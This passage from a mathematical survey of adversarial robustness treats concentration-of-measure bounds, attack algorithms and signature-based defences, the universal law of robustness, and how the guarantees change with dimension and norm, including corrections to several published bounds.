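Both algorithms treat the classifier as a black box. They need random inputs from the data distribution and a test of whether a point is in the error region. The test requires the point's true label as well as the classifier's prediction. An attacker who only wants to change the prediction does not need true labels, because the target is then the set of inputs to which the classifier gives a different label.

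Most of the points the algorithm tests are far from the original input, because it fills in all the later coordinates at random. Etesami and colleagues proved that any efficient algorithm for arbitrary error regions must test points far from the input, even though the error it has to find is close. Their proof uses inputs with coordinates of +1 or −1 and gives each coordinate a secret sign. A point is an error if the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by its secret sign, is at most zero.

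With a million coordinates, this sum is typically about 1,000 in size. From a sum of 1,000, the attacker can reach an error by flipping 500 coordinates that contribute +1. Flipping 500 at random typically changes the sum by only about 45, so tests of random nearby points practically always find no errors and give the attacker no information about the signs. The attacker can instead learn the signs from random points far away. The share of errors is about 0.08 percentage points higher for one value of the first coordinate than for the other, and several million samples for each value are enough to tell which value has the higher share.

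These algorithms are proofs of principle, not practical attacks. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody bound their running time by a multiple of n¹², which is 10³⁶ for 1,000 coordinates. The time also grows as errors become rarer, because the algorithm has to find some errors by random sampling. At an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, like that of one quadratic network in the concentric spheres experiment, it would need more than 10²⁰ samples. The attack on the spheres found errors of comparable rarity within 1,000 steps because it followed the network's gradient. A classifier that the general algorithm can't attack efficiently may therefore still be easy to attack for someone who knows how the classifier works.

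### Carrying the result to other spaces

Etesami and colleagues extended their result to Gaussian data in the L1 norm by translating each input into bits, running the algorithm there and translating the answer back. They represent each coordinate by n bits, whose number of ones roughly follows a normal distribution. A translation of this kind has to meet three conditions:

- it turns random points of either space into nearly random points of the other;
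- translating back does not stretch distances by more than a known factor;
- a point translated there and back ends up close to where it started.

The n coordinates become n² bits, so the algorithm changes about n of these bits. Each changed bit moves a coordinate by about 1/√n, which gives a total L1 distance of about √n.

The argument for the L2 norm is cruder. Gaussian coordinates are rarely much larger than √(ln n), so changing about √n of them moves a point by about n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Rescaling gives a similar result for the sphere. The next table shows how the distances grow with n for a fixed error rate, again without logarithmic factors.

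| Space and distance | Errors exist within | Algorithm finds errors within |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coordinates, Hamming | √n | √n |
| Gaussian, L1 | √n | √n |
| Gaussian with σ = 1, L2 | a constant | n^(1/4) |
| Sphere of radius 1, L2 | 1/√n | 1/n^(1/4) |

In the last two rows, the algorithm's distance shrinks relative to the typical distance between two points, but too slowly to match the distance at which errors exist. In 150,528 dimensions, n^(1/4) is about 20, so the algorithm finds errors at roughly 20 times the distance at which they exist, ignoring constants and logarithms. The 2019 paper did not close this gap or give an algorithmic version of Talagrand's stronger inequality, in which the weight on each coordinate may depend on the whole input. The method does not work for the L-infinity norm, because changing a single coordinate can be a large change in that norm.

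The gap is more serious for data with dependent coordinates, such as photographs. Etesami and colleagues' version for coin-tossing protocols allows dependent coordinates, but it draws each later coordinate afresh after the attacker has changed earlier ones. With a finished photograph, changing an early pixel would mean redrawing the pixels after it, which could produce an entirely different picture.

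### A task that only unlimited attackers can break

Dependence between coordinates can protect a classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed tasks in which errors lie close to typical inputs but no efficient attacker can find them. The tasks use digital signatures, short strings that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can produce.

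The construction starts with any classifier that has adversarial examples. In the new task, each input x comes with a signature of x and the public key for checking it, and every input has its own pair of keys. An error-correcting code keeps the public key readable even if an attacker changes a fixed share of the encoded bits. If the signature is valid, the new classifier labels x as the original classifier would. Otherwise it reports tampering, which counts as a failure for the attacker.

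Suppose an error lies within 10 bit flips of x, the signature has 256 bits and the code tolerates 100,000 changed bits. An attacker with unlimited time can change the 10 bits and try the 2²⁵⁶ possible signatures until one is valid, so 266 flips are enough. An efficient attacker can't forge the signature, and replacing the key with one whose secret half the attacker knows would take more than 100,000 flips. The adversarial risk against efficient attackers is therefore practically the same as the ordinary error rate.

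This doesn't contradict the result for independent coordinates, since a signature depends on everything it signs. If the coordinates were independent, almost no input would carry a valid signature. The version for dependent coordinates doesn't help the attacker either. The attacker could change x and draw a new key and signature to match, but the new key would differ from the original in far too many bits.

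Some systems, such as those that read traffic signs, have to give an answer even when they suspect tampering. Garg and colleagues therefore built a second task, in which the label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't. Each input contains many copies of its signature, and the classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0 without spoiling every copy, which takes too many changes. One forged copy is enough to turn a 0 into a 1, but only an attacker with unlimited computing power can forge it. Such attackers therefore succeed on half of all inputs, and efficient ones on practically none. These successes count in the corrupted-instance sense, but an input with one valid copy among many invalid ones never occurs in the data, so it is debatable whether its true label is still 0.

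Both constructions assume that secure signatures exist, which nobody has proved. Garg and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. For any input, one can write a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when there is a misclassified point within distance b. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, and the data are easy to sample, one can generate formulas that almost always have a solution that no efficient algorithm can find. A proof that such a defence works would therefore prove that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard even on average.

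Computational hardness can also work against the defender. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but is infeasible to learn. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), who extend this work in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, note that one of these results relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Garg and colleagues added signatures to a task of this type. In the resulting task, every efficient learner produces a classifier that attackers with unlimited computing power can break, but some classifier withstands all efficient attackers. They left open whether any natural task, such as recognising images, offers similar protection.

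## The general theorem for concentrated spaces

The existence proofs for the sphere, bit strings and Gaussian data each begin with the set that expands least, which is a cap, a Hamming ball or a half-space, respectively. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that an upper bound on the concentration function α is enough, so a proof does not need to identify this set.

### Expanding the errors twice

Write ε for the error rate μ(E). The theorem has two parts:

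- If ε > α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
- At least 1 − α(b₂) of all inputs then lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

α covers only sets with probability at least 1/2, so the proof of the first part applies it to the set of inputs far from any error rather than to E.

1. Suppose the claim is false, so that E expanded by b₁ has probability at most one half. Let S contain all the other inputs, which are farther than b₁ from every error. S has probability at least one half.
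2. By the definition of α, the b₁-expansion of S has probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − ε.
3. The probabilities of this expansion and of E add up to more than 1, so the two sets share a point x.
4. Since x lies in the expansion of S, some point y of S is within b₁ of x. But x is an error, so y is within b₁ of an error and can't belong to S. This is a contradiction.

(In some spaces S comes arbitrarily close to distance b₁ from x without reaching it. The result then holds for every distance above b₁.)

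For the second part, the expanded error region holds more than half of the probability, so the definition of α now applies to it. Expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out probability at most α(b₂), and every point in the larger region is within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The argument predates its use for classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues take the same result from Michel Ledoux's 2001 book on concentration. The argument also works if E is any other set of undesirable inputs.

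On the sphere and for Gaussian data, splitting the expansion into two steps does not weaken the result if α is known exactly. With σ = 1 and 1% error, b₁ and b₂ are both 2.33, and they add up to 4.65, the same value the isoperimetric inequality gives. The result becomes weaker only when a simpler upper bound replaces α.

### Normal Lévy families

In a normal Lévy family, the same constants k₁ and k₂ give a bound for every dimension n:

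α(b) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂b²n).

Let γ be the share of inputs that may remain uncovered. Solving for the two distances shows that at least 1 − γ of all inputs have an error within any distance greater than

[√ln(k₁/ε) + √ln(k₁/γ)] / √(k₂n).

The November 2018 version of the paper writes the distance as a single square root of the sum of the two logarithms, but its proof adds two distances, so the formula should be a sum of two square roots. The printed formula fails on the sphere, where Aubrun and colleagues' bound gives k₁ = k₂ = ½. With n = 500 and ε = γ = 1%, the sum of roots is 0.25 and the single root is 0.18. If the errors form a cap, only about 95% of points lie within 0.18 of them, and covering 99% takes a distance of 0.21. The printed distance is too short by a factor of at most √2, so the mistake doesn't change how the result depends on n.

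The next table shows how much weaker the general theorem's bounds are than those from inequalities for particular spaces. In each case, 99% of inputs lie within the listed distance of an error when the error rate is 1%.

| Space and distance | Bound on α(b) | General theorem | Specific inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere of radius 1, n = 500, L2 | ½·exp(−nb²/2) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Gaussian with σ = 1, L2 | ½·exp(−b²/2) | 5.6 | 4.65 |
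| Unit cube, L2 | exp(−πb²) | 2.4 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 independent coordinates, Hamming | 2·exp(−b²/n) | 146 | 96 |

### Why both 1/√n and √n appear

Mahloujifar and colleagues give the size of the changes an attacker needs as order √n in their abstract but 1/√n in their theorem, because the two use different units. The definition of a normal Lévy family suits spaces where the typical distance between two random points stays about the same as n grows, as on the sphere of radius 1. Two random strings of n bits differ in about n/2 places, so the definition fits them only if distance is the share of bits that differ. Changing √n bits then moves a string a distance of 1/√n.

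If we count flips instead, we replace b with b/n, which turns exp(−k₂b²n) into exp(−k₂b²/n). The distance in the theorem becomes n times as large, so 1/√n becomes √n. For Gaussian data with σ = 1, the scaling is between these two, because the distance to an error doesn't depend on n. Two random points are about √(2n) apart.

In all three cases, the distance to an error shrinks like 1/√n relative to the distance between two random inputs. With 1% error and 1,000 bits, 74 flips are enough to reach an error from 99% of strings, which is 15% of the distance between two random strings. With 100,000 bits, it takes 736 flips, or 1.5% of the distance between two random strings.

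### Very rare errors and average distances

The distance depends on √(ln(1/ε)/n), so it shrinks to zero even if errors become rarer as the dimension grows, provided that ln(1/ε) grows more slowly than n. Mahloujifar and colleagues call such error rates sub-exponential. For example, an error rate of exp(−√n) on the unit sphere is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ in 10,000 dimensions, yet at least half of all points lie within 0.14 of an error. In a million dimensions, the error rate is below 10⁻⁴³⁴ and the distance falls to 0.045. The distance still shrinks to zero if the share of points farther than that from any error must also be sub-exponentially small.

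If the error rate shrinks exponentially with n, the guaranteed distance no longer goes to zero relative to the distance between two random inputs. The error rate shrinks this fast for two Gaussian classes whose centres move apart in proportion to √n.

The concentration function also bounds the average distance to an error. To calculate an average distance, one can add up, over all z, the share of inputs that are farther than z from an error. Up to b₁ this share is at most 1 − ε. Beyond b₁ it is at most α(z − b₁). The average is therefore at most

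(1 − ε)·b₁ + ∫₀^∞ α(z) dz.

In a normal Lévy family, the integral is at most k₁√π/(2√(k₂n)), so the average also shrinks like 1/√n. For the 500-dimensional sphere with 1% error, the bound is 0.15, while the average distance to a cap is 0.10. The bound is loose because it is computed as if the adversarial risk stayed at 1% until b₁ and then jumped to one half.

An attacker who only wants to raise the error rate to a target does not need to change the inputs farthest from the error region. Mahloujifar and colleagues define target-error robustness as the smallest average change, over all inputs, that reaches the target. In the cap example, raising the error rate from 1% to 50% requires an average change of only 0.034.

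### Other concentrated spaces

Mahloujifar and colleagues list several other normal Lévy families, including the solid ball and the group of rotations in n dimensions, where the distance between two rotation matrices is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. They suggest that natural spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not, but leave open whether images form one.

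Permutations are also on the list, and they show how to prove concentration without knowing which sets expand least. Suppose each input is a ranking of n items, all rankings are equally likely, and the distance between two rankings is the number of positions in which they differ. The positions aren't independent, because each item appears only once, so Talagrand's inequality for product spaces doesn't apply. A martingale argument, which reveals the ranking one position at a time, works instead:

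1. Let f be the distance from a random ranking to the nearest error, and follow the expected value of f as positions are revealed.
2. Compare two possible items for the next position. Swapping these two items turns any ranking with one of them there into a ranking with the other, and changes only two positions. The expected value of f therefore differs by at most 2 between the two cases.
3. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, f exceeds its average by s or more with probability at most exp(−s²/(2n)), and the same bound holds for falling below it.

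The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most √(2n·ln(1/ε)), as in the argument from McDiarmid's inequality. With 1,000 items and 1% error, the average is at most 96 positions, and 99% of rankings lie within 192 positions of an error. By comparison, two random rankings differ in about 999 positions.

A lower bound on curvature is often enough to show that a curved space is concentrated. Ricci curvature measures how much more slowly volume grows around a point than it would in flat space. In 1980 Mikhail Gromov extended Lévy's inequality to closed spaces whose Ricci curvature is at least that of some sphere of the same dimension. Sets in such a space expand at least as fast as caps on that sphere.

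A curvature bound also gives a log-Sobolev inequality, which bounds how unevenly a function's values are distributed in terms of the function's slopes. A short calculation called the Herbst argument then gives concentration around the mean. Aubrun and colleagues note that, on the sphere, this argument bounds the chance that a function with slope at most 1 exceeds its mean by t at exp(−(n−1)t²/2). This is only slightly weaker than their own result, which has n in place of n − 1.

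Mahloujifar and colleagues also mention proofs that use eigenvalues of the Laplacian, an operator that describes how heat spreads through a space. A bound on the lowest non-zero eigenvalue generally gives a weaker result, with b instead of b² in the exponent. The two-step theorem still applies, but the distance grows in proportion to ln(1/ε) instead of its square root.

### Quantum classifiers

A state of q qubits is a vector of length 1 with d = 2^q complex coordinates, so the dimension doubles with each qubit. Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, applied the two-step theorem to classifiers of random quantum states. They produce a random state by applying a random matrix from the special unitary group SU(d) to a fixed state. The group's Ricci curvature is d/2, which gives

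α(b) ≤ √2·exp(−b²d/4),

using the same distance between matrices as for rotations.

Liu and Wittek repeat the single square root. With the sum of roots, if the error rate is 1%, then 99% of matrices are within 0.28 of an error for 10 qubits and within 0.009 for 20. Each additional qubit shortens the distance by a factor of √2. Changing the matrix moves the state by no more than the matrix itself moves, while two random states are typically 1.41 apart.

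They also conclude that ruling out such small attacks would require testing on the order of d⁴ copies of a state. But their conversion from distance to fidelity, a measure of the overlap between two states, reverses an inequality. A correct conversion requires a precision of order 1/d instead of 1/d², and the same counting method then gives d² copies, a number that still grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

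Random states may be a poor model of the states a quantum computer would classify in practice. *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) studied states that encode data generated smoothly from Gaussian variables. Robustness for these states decreased only polynomially with the number of qubits.

### Aiming for a particular label

A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label. The two-step theorem covers this case if we define the error region as only the errors with that label, which requires the classifier to already produce that label by mistake on some inputs. Suppose a classifier on the 500-dimensional sphere errs on 1% of points, divided equally among ten wrong labels. Lévy's inequality then implies that, for each wrong label, 99% of points lie within 0.24 of an error with that label, compared with 0.21 for an error of any kind.

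Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this condition by using the corrupted-instance definition on the unit cube. The target is then the whole region to which the classifier gives the chosen label, whether correctly or not. Suppose that this region has volume at least V, and let U be the density bound of the attacker's starting class. Expanding the region by slightly more than

b₀ = √(ln(1/V)/π)

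covers over half of the cube, and a further b leaves out a volume of at most exp(−πb²). At least 1 − U·exp(−πb²) of the starting class therefore already has the chosen label or lies within b₀ + b of a point that does.

Choosing the label adds b₀ to the distance, which is 0.86 if the target region fills a tenth of the cube and 1.48 if it fills a thousandth. b₀ doesn't depend on the dimension n as long as the region's volume V doesn't. If V shrinks exponentially with n, b₀ grows like √n, as fast as the diagonal of the cube.

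Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the relative increase in distance from targeting a label vanishes in high dimensions. This is because they fix the mean squared change per colour value, so b grows like √n while b₀ stays constant. If we instead fix the guarantee at 99%, b doesn't grow either. For U = 1,000 and V = 0.001, b is then 1.91 and b₀ is 1.48, so choosing the label adds 77% to the distance in every dimension.

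In their experiments, targeted attacks on images of 64 × 64 pixels required 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones, which makes the perturbations almost twice as long. At 400 × 400 pixels, the ratio was lower on two datasets, at 2.3 and 2.6, but higher on the third, at 3.9. The theorem can't explain these results because its guarantee, like that of the untargeted theorem, is vacuous for these images.

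### Smooth fitting needs many parameters

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke used the same geometry in 2021 to study how large a model must be. Their "universal law of robustness" concerns a model with p adjustable parameters that predicts a number from an input in n dimensions. The model's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs, so small changes to the input have little effect when L is small.

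Suppose that the labels of m training examples contain random noise, and that the model fits them more closely than the noise level by a margin η. For concentrated inputs with a typical length of about 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, L must be at least

η·√(mn/p).

The reasoning has three steps:

1. In a concentrated space, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√n of its mean at almost every point.
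2. To fit the noise, the function's small deviations from its mean must match the noise at the training points. A function chosen in advance does this with probability of at most about exp(−η²mn/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can produce roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about η²mn/L².

With m = 50,000 examples in n = 3,072 dimensions, about 50,000 parameters are enough for an ordinary fit, but a smooth fit takes about 154 million. A smooth function on a concentrated space is nearly constant, so it has to fit the noise with a separate bump at each training point, and it takes about n numbers to locate each bump. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) constructs a two-layer ReLU network with 2m units, and so about 2mn parameters, that fits all the labels smoothly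 if the dimension is high and the training points are well separated.

Bubeck and Sellke's proof requires a limit on the size of the network's weights, and they found three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. Shmalo proved that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor, which nearly settles an earlier conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj for such networks. The output of a two-layer ReLU network is piecewise linear, with kinks along hyperplanes. Kinks along different hyperplanes can't cancel each other, so a network with a small Lipschitz constant can have only small kinks. That limits the number of different functions such networks can represent, even though their weights are unlimited.

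The Lipschitz constant is of little use for a classifier, whose output jumps from one label to another. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers to choose from. They showed that if p is at least m and a classifier fits noisy labels, this distance is at most of order √(p/(mn)), so a large distance again requires about mn parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance increased with the width of the network.

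For a single concentrated distribution, however, the two-step theorem already limits this distance to order 1/√n whenever two labels each have a substantial share of the inputs, regardless of the classifier's number of parameters. Extra parameters can raise the average distance above this limit only if the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same label and confines the other label to tiny regions around training points. Von Berg and colleagues note that their results extend to mixtures of concentrated distributions, in which well-separated classes avoid this problem.

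*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the law's other assumptions to cover mixtures, models with several outputs, and training examples drawn from a Markov chain, in which each example depends on the one before. These versions hold in any sufficiently concentrated metric probability space, though the Markov chain version also needs a mild technical condition. Peter also proved the law for spaces with the weaker concentration that eigenvalue bounds give, but only if the number of parameters is at most of order m, up to logarithms. This result implies that in high dimensions a smooth fit needs more than about m parameters, but not that it needs mn. Peter proved that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable under the weaker assumption.

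Meeting the law's requirement doesn't make a model robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, which train only the last layer of a network and leave the others random. These models remained sensitive to small changes however many parameters they had.

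## How the bounds change with dimension and with the norm

The distances in the earlier sections use different units, so to make them comparable, the next table divides each one by the typical size of a data point in the same norm. For images, that size is the distance from a completely black image. Every row assumes an error rate of 1% and a large number of dimensions n. At least 99% of points have an error within the listed distance, whatever the error region. The last column gives an error region for which the full distance is necessary, if there is one.

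| Space and norm | Distance | Typical size of a point | Ratio | Ratio at n = 3,072 | Region that needs the full distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere of radius 1, L2 | 4.65/√n | 1 | 4.65/√n | 8.4% | cap |
| Gaussian with σ = 1, L2 | 4.65 | √n | 4.65/√n | 8.4% | any half-space |
| Unit cube, L2 | 1.86 | 0.58√n | 3.2/√n | 5.8% | none |
| Gaussian with σ = 1, L1 | 4.65√n | 0.80n | 5.8/√n | 10.5% | half-space that weights all coordinates equally |
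| Unit cube, L1 | 1.86√n | 0.5n | 3.7/√n | 6.7% | none |
| Fair bits, Hamming | 2.33√n | 0.5n | 4.65/√n | 8.4% | Hamming ball |
| Unit cube, Hamming | 3.03√n | n | 3.03/√n | 5.5% | probably none |
| Gaussian with σ = 1, L-infinity | 4.65 | 3.7 at n = 3,072 | falls very slowly | 126% | half-space that depends on one coordinate |
| Unit cube, L-infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | x₁ ≤ 0.01 needs 0.98 |

The L1 rows follow from the L2 rows because a change of L2 length d has L1 length at most d√n. Even where no error region is as far away as the bound allows, the bound is of the right order. In the cube, for example, errors among the darkest 1% of images are 1.34 away in L2 distance, and the bound is 1.86.

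For L2, L1 and Hamming distance, the ratio falls like 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of coordinates halves it. As with Gaussian data in L2, the ratio can fall because the points' norms grow, even if the errors get no closer. For example, if someone appends 1,000 coordinates of pure noise to every input, the ratio falls, but a classifier can ignore the new coordinates, and then an attacker gains nothing by changing them.

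The ratio still matters for images, because a change of fixed L2 length is usually harder to see when it spreads over more pixels. But norms are only a rough guide to visibility. In an example from Shafahi and colleagues, an L-infinity attack makes a network label a photograph of an ox as a traffic light. The attack visibly distorts the smooth sky, whereas changes to only some of the pixels can go unnoticed in the grass.

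### Why L-infinity is different

In the L-infinity norm, an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε at once. Such a change can have an L2 length of ε√n, which is much larger than ε in high dimensions, but the extra length doesn't help the attacker against some error regions.

Whether a point of the unit cube lies in the half where x₁ ≤ ½ depends only on its first coordinate. The ε-expansion of that half is therefore the set where x₁ ≤ ½ + ε, which has volume ½ + ε in any number of dimensions. For ε = 8/255, a common limit in tests on CIFAR-10, the expansion covers 53.1% of the cube.

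The half of the cube with average brightness below 0.5 expands much more. In 3,072 dimensions, the average of a random point's coordinates has a standard deviation of only 0.0052. Shifting every value by 8/255 moves the average by six standard deviations, so the expansion covers all but about one point in a billion. A theorem about every classifier must also apply to regions like x₁ ≤ ½, so it cannot guarantee an expanded volume above ½ + ε.

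Shafahi and colleagues' cube theorem gives the same numbers in this norm as in L2. They point out that some sets nearly attain the bound, so a better proof could hardly improve it. Their refinement for labels that fill little of the cube does improve it somewhat. If a label fills a thousandth of the cube and the density bound U is 1,000, at least 23% of the class is misclassified or within 8/255 of another label. This figure doesn't depend on the dimension either.

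They also describe the L-infinity guarantee as much stronger on the sphere than on the cube, but the difference is mostly one of scale. On the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, 99% of points lie within 0.084 of an error, and a point's largest coordinate is typically only about 0.067. Relative to the size of the data, the guarantee is no stronger than for the cube.

For Gaussian data with σ = 1, Prescott and colleagues proved that the same isoperimetric inequality holds in L-infinity as in L2. The L-infinity size of a change never exceeds its L2 size, so the L-infinity expansion of a set contains its L2 expansion. The bound cannot be improved, because the half-space {x₁ ≥ t} expands by the same amount in both norms. If this half-space is the error set and the error rate is 1%, the median distance to it is 2.33 in every dimension, more than twice the standard deviation of a coordinate.

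The next table compares the two norms for Gaussian data by dividing 4.65, the distance that covers 99% of points, by a typical point's size.

| Dimension | Share of L2 length | Share of largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 269% | 368% |
| 784 | 17% | 140% |
| 3,072 | 8.4% | 126% |
| 150,528 | 1.2% | 102% |

The last column falls only because the largest of n normal coordinates slowly grows, roughly like √(2 ln n).

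Prescott and colleagues checked their result on random points in 784 dimensions. If every coordinate may change by up to 1, a region with half of the probability must expand to at least 84.13%. Their search among half-spaces found one that expanded to 84.18%. An earlier method built regions from boxes, and every region it found expanded to 100%.

### The distance to a flat boundary

The two halves of the cube differ in the direction of their boundary. Let the error region be the half-space {x : w·x ≥ t}, where w, the boundary's normal, has L2 length 1. Let x be a point with w·x = 0, which is the median of w·x for Gaussian data centred on zero.

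1. A change δ reaches an error if w·δ ≥ t.
2. By Hölder's inequality, w·δ is at most ‖w‖_q·‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Mathematicians call the q-norm the dual of the p-norm.
3. The change therefore needs a size of at least t/‖w‖_q, and a suitable choice of δ achieves this.

The L2 norm is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals. Under the L-infinity norm, the best attack changes every coordinate by the same amount, increasing those with positive weight in w and decreasing those with negative weight. Under L1, it puts the whole change into the coordinate with the largest weight in absolute value. The next table gives the size of the smallest successful change for t = 2.33 and n = 3,072.

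| Norm of the change | w lies along one axis | w has equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | t = 2.33 | t√n = 129 |
| L2 | t = 2.33 | t = 2.33 |
| L-infinity | t = 2.33 | t/√n = 0.042 |

Suppose two half-spaces each have a probability of 1% under Gaussian data, where one depends on a single coordinate and the other weights all coordinates equally. The single-coordinate half-space is the most robust possible in L-infinity, but in L1 it is far easier to reach than the equal-weight one.

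Most directions are dense, with similar weight on many coordinates. The L1 norm of a random unit normal vector is about 0.80√n, which gives an L-infinity distance of 0.053 in this example, not much more than the minimum. If a boundary depends equally on k coordinates and not on the rest, the L-infinity distance is t/√k. A classifier that used only 100 of the 3,072 values equally could be more than five times as robust in L-infinity as one that used all of them equally and had the same error rate.

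Prescott and colleagues used the distance formula to search for robust regions in real data. A half-space works well for L-infinity if the data vary a lot along its normal and the normal has a small L1 norm. The search starts from the directions of greatest variation and raises their weights to higher powers, which moves each direction closer to an axis. On CIFAR-10, it found a half-space containing 5.2% of test images, and expanding the half-space by ε = 8/255 raised this to only 6.3%.

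### Many weak clues

Image classifiers often behave more like the dense case. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the network's loss, which is the best L-infinity attack on a flat boundary. The slides *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Dohmatob, 2019) illustrate the attack with a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels "airliner" after changes of at most 0.005 to each value. On an image with 150,528 values, such changes can add up to an L2 length of 1.9.

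The slides also include an example by Tsipras and colleagues that explains why a classifier might use a dense boundary. The label is +1 or −1, with equal probability. One feature of the input equals the label 70% of the time. Every other feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean equal to the label times a small number η, so each is only weakly correlated with the label.

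Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A classifier that averages them is wrong on 0.13% of inputs. If an attacker shifts each feature by 0.06 against the label, which is 6% of the feature's standard deviation, the classifier is right on only 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 70% of the time, and no change smaller than 1 can turn its correct answers into wrong ones.

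In the example, every classifier that uses only the weak features errs on at least half of all inputs if an attacker can change each feature by 0.03. This follows from a theorem by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, presented by Dohmatob, about pairing points of one class with points of the other. If an attacker can move both members of a pair to the same place, any classifier fails on at least one of them. Here, we pair each point of class +1 with the point whose weak features are all 0.06 lower. These partners have exactly the distribution of class −1, and an attacker can move both members of a pair to their midpoint by changing each weak feature by 0.03.

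This L-infinity bound is strong because it uses the positions of the two classes as well as the geometry of the space. According to Prescott and colleagues, however, the method gives bounds close to zero for image datasets in L-infinity.

### An incorrect L-infinity bound

Dohmatob's theorem about single classes appeared at a conference as *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019). The latest online version of the paper includes a corollary for other norms. For a Gaussian class with standard deviation σ, of which a classifier mislabels a share p, the corollary limits the average L-infinity distance to an error to

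(σ/√n)·(√(ln(1/p)) + √(π/2)).

An imperfect classifier need not be vulnerable to L-infinity changes of order σ/√n. A classifier that errs on the half-space {x₁ ≥ 2.33} is a counterexample, because its errors depend only on x₁. The table uses n = 3,072, σ = 1 and p = 1%.

| Quantity | Corollary | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Average L-infinity distance to an error | at most 0.061 | 2.33 |
| Share still correctly labelled under changes of 0.11 | at most 1% | 98.7% |

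The mistake is in the conversion between norms. In the proof, Dohmatob expands the error region by ε√n in L2 and assumes that every point of this expansion lies within ε of the region in L-infinity. An L-infinity change of size ε has an L2 length of at most ε√n, but the converse is false because a change of L2 length ε√n can fall entirely on one coordinate, in which case its L-infinity size is also ε√n.

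Dohmatob repeated the L-infinity bound in the October 2019 slides. The main theorem, which uses L2 distance in flat space, does not depend on the faulty step. The corollary still holds for L1, L2 and the norms between them, where the conversion is valid, although the formula for the average distance needs the missing factor of 2 under its first root. For L-infinity, replacing σ/√n with σ gives a correct bound, again with the factor of 2, but this bound no longer improves with dimension.

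Dohmatob's experiments appeared to confirm the original corollary. One used simulated data in which every coordinate was equally informative about the class. As the permitted L-infinity change grew, a trained network's accuracy fell slowly at first and then collapsed beyond a threshold of order σ/√n. A network with 98% accuracy on MNIST showed a similar collapse. On the simulated data, a good classifier weights the coordinates about equally, so its boundary depends on many coordinates and should lie at a distance of order 1/√n. That experiment agrees with the formula for flat boundaries, but it doesn't support a bound for every classifier.

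### Enlarging images by repeating pixels

In most of the calculations so far, a larger n has meant more independent coordinates, but the pixels that a larger image adds are usually similar to their neighbours. Shafahi and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the new pixels add no information, by replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a 28 × 28 image becomes 56 × 56.

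Their theorem concerns the limit that applies to all classifiers. Suppose that, for every classifier of the original digits, a random image of some class has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with probability at least p. Then for every classifier of the enlarged digits, a random image of that class has one within bε with probability at least p. The converse also holds. The proof turns a classifier for either size into one for the other:

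1. Take any classifier for large images. To classify a small image, enlarge it and apply that classifier. By assumption, changes of length ε fool this combination with probability at least p. Enlarging repeats each change b² times and so multiplies its L2 length by b. Changes of length bε therefore fool the classifier for large images.
2. For the converse, take any classifier for small images. To classify a large image, average each block and apply that classifier. By assumption, changes of length bε fool this combination. Averaging divides the length of a change by at least b, so changes of length at most ε fool the classifier for small images.

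Repeating pixels also multiplies the image's L2 length by b, so the ratio of the limit to that length stays the same. With b = 4, the image has 16 times as many values. If the new values were independent, the ratio would be a quarter as large, according to the table at the start of this section.

The proof also works for L1, where the limit and the image's norm both grow by a factor of b², and for L-infinity, where neither changes. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that an analogous result holds for Hamming distance, but the averaging step fails there. Altering one pixel in each of many blocks changes all of their averages, so averaging doesn't reduce the number of changes.

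They explain the theorem by saying that U grows exactly as fast as the exponential term in their cube bound shrinks. But when coordinates are copied exactly, each class has zero volume in the larger cube, so U is infinite and the cube bound gives no guarantee. The effective dimension of Gaussian data explains the result better. Repeating every coordinate b² times multiplies both the total variance and the largest variance by b², so the effective dimension stays the same.

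### Experiments on enlarged digits and CIFAR-10

In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues also measured how easily L2 attacks fooled networks trained on digits of different sizes. After ordinary training, the networks for enlarged digits were much easier to fool than the network for the original ones. The theorem rules out a lower maximum achievable robustness for enlarged digits as the cause, so they attributed the result to weak training.

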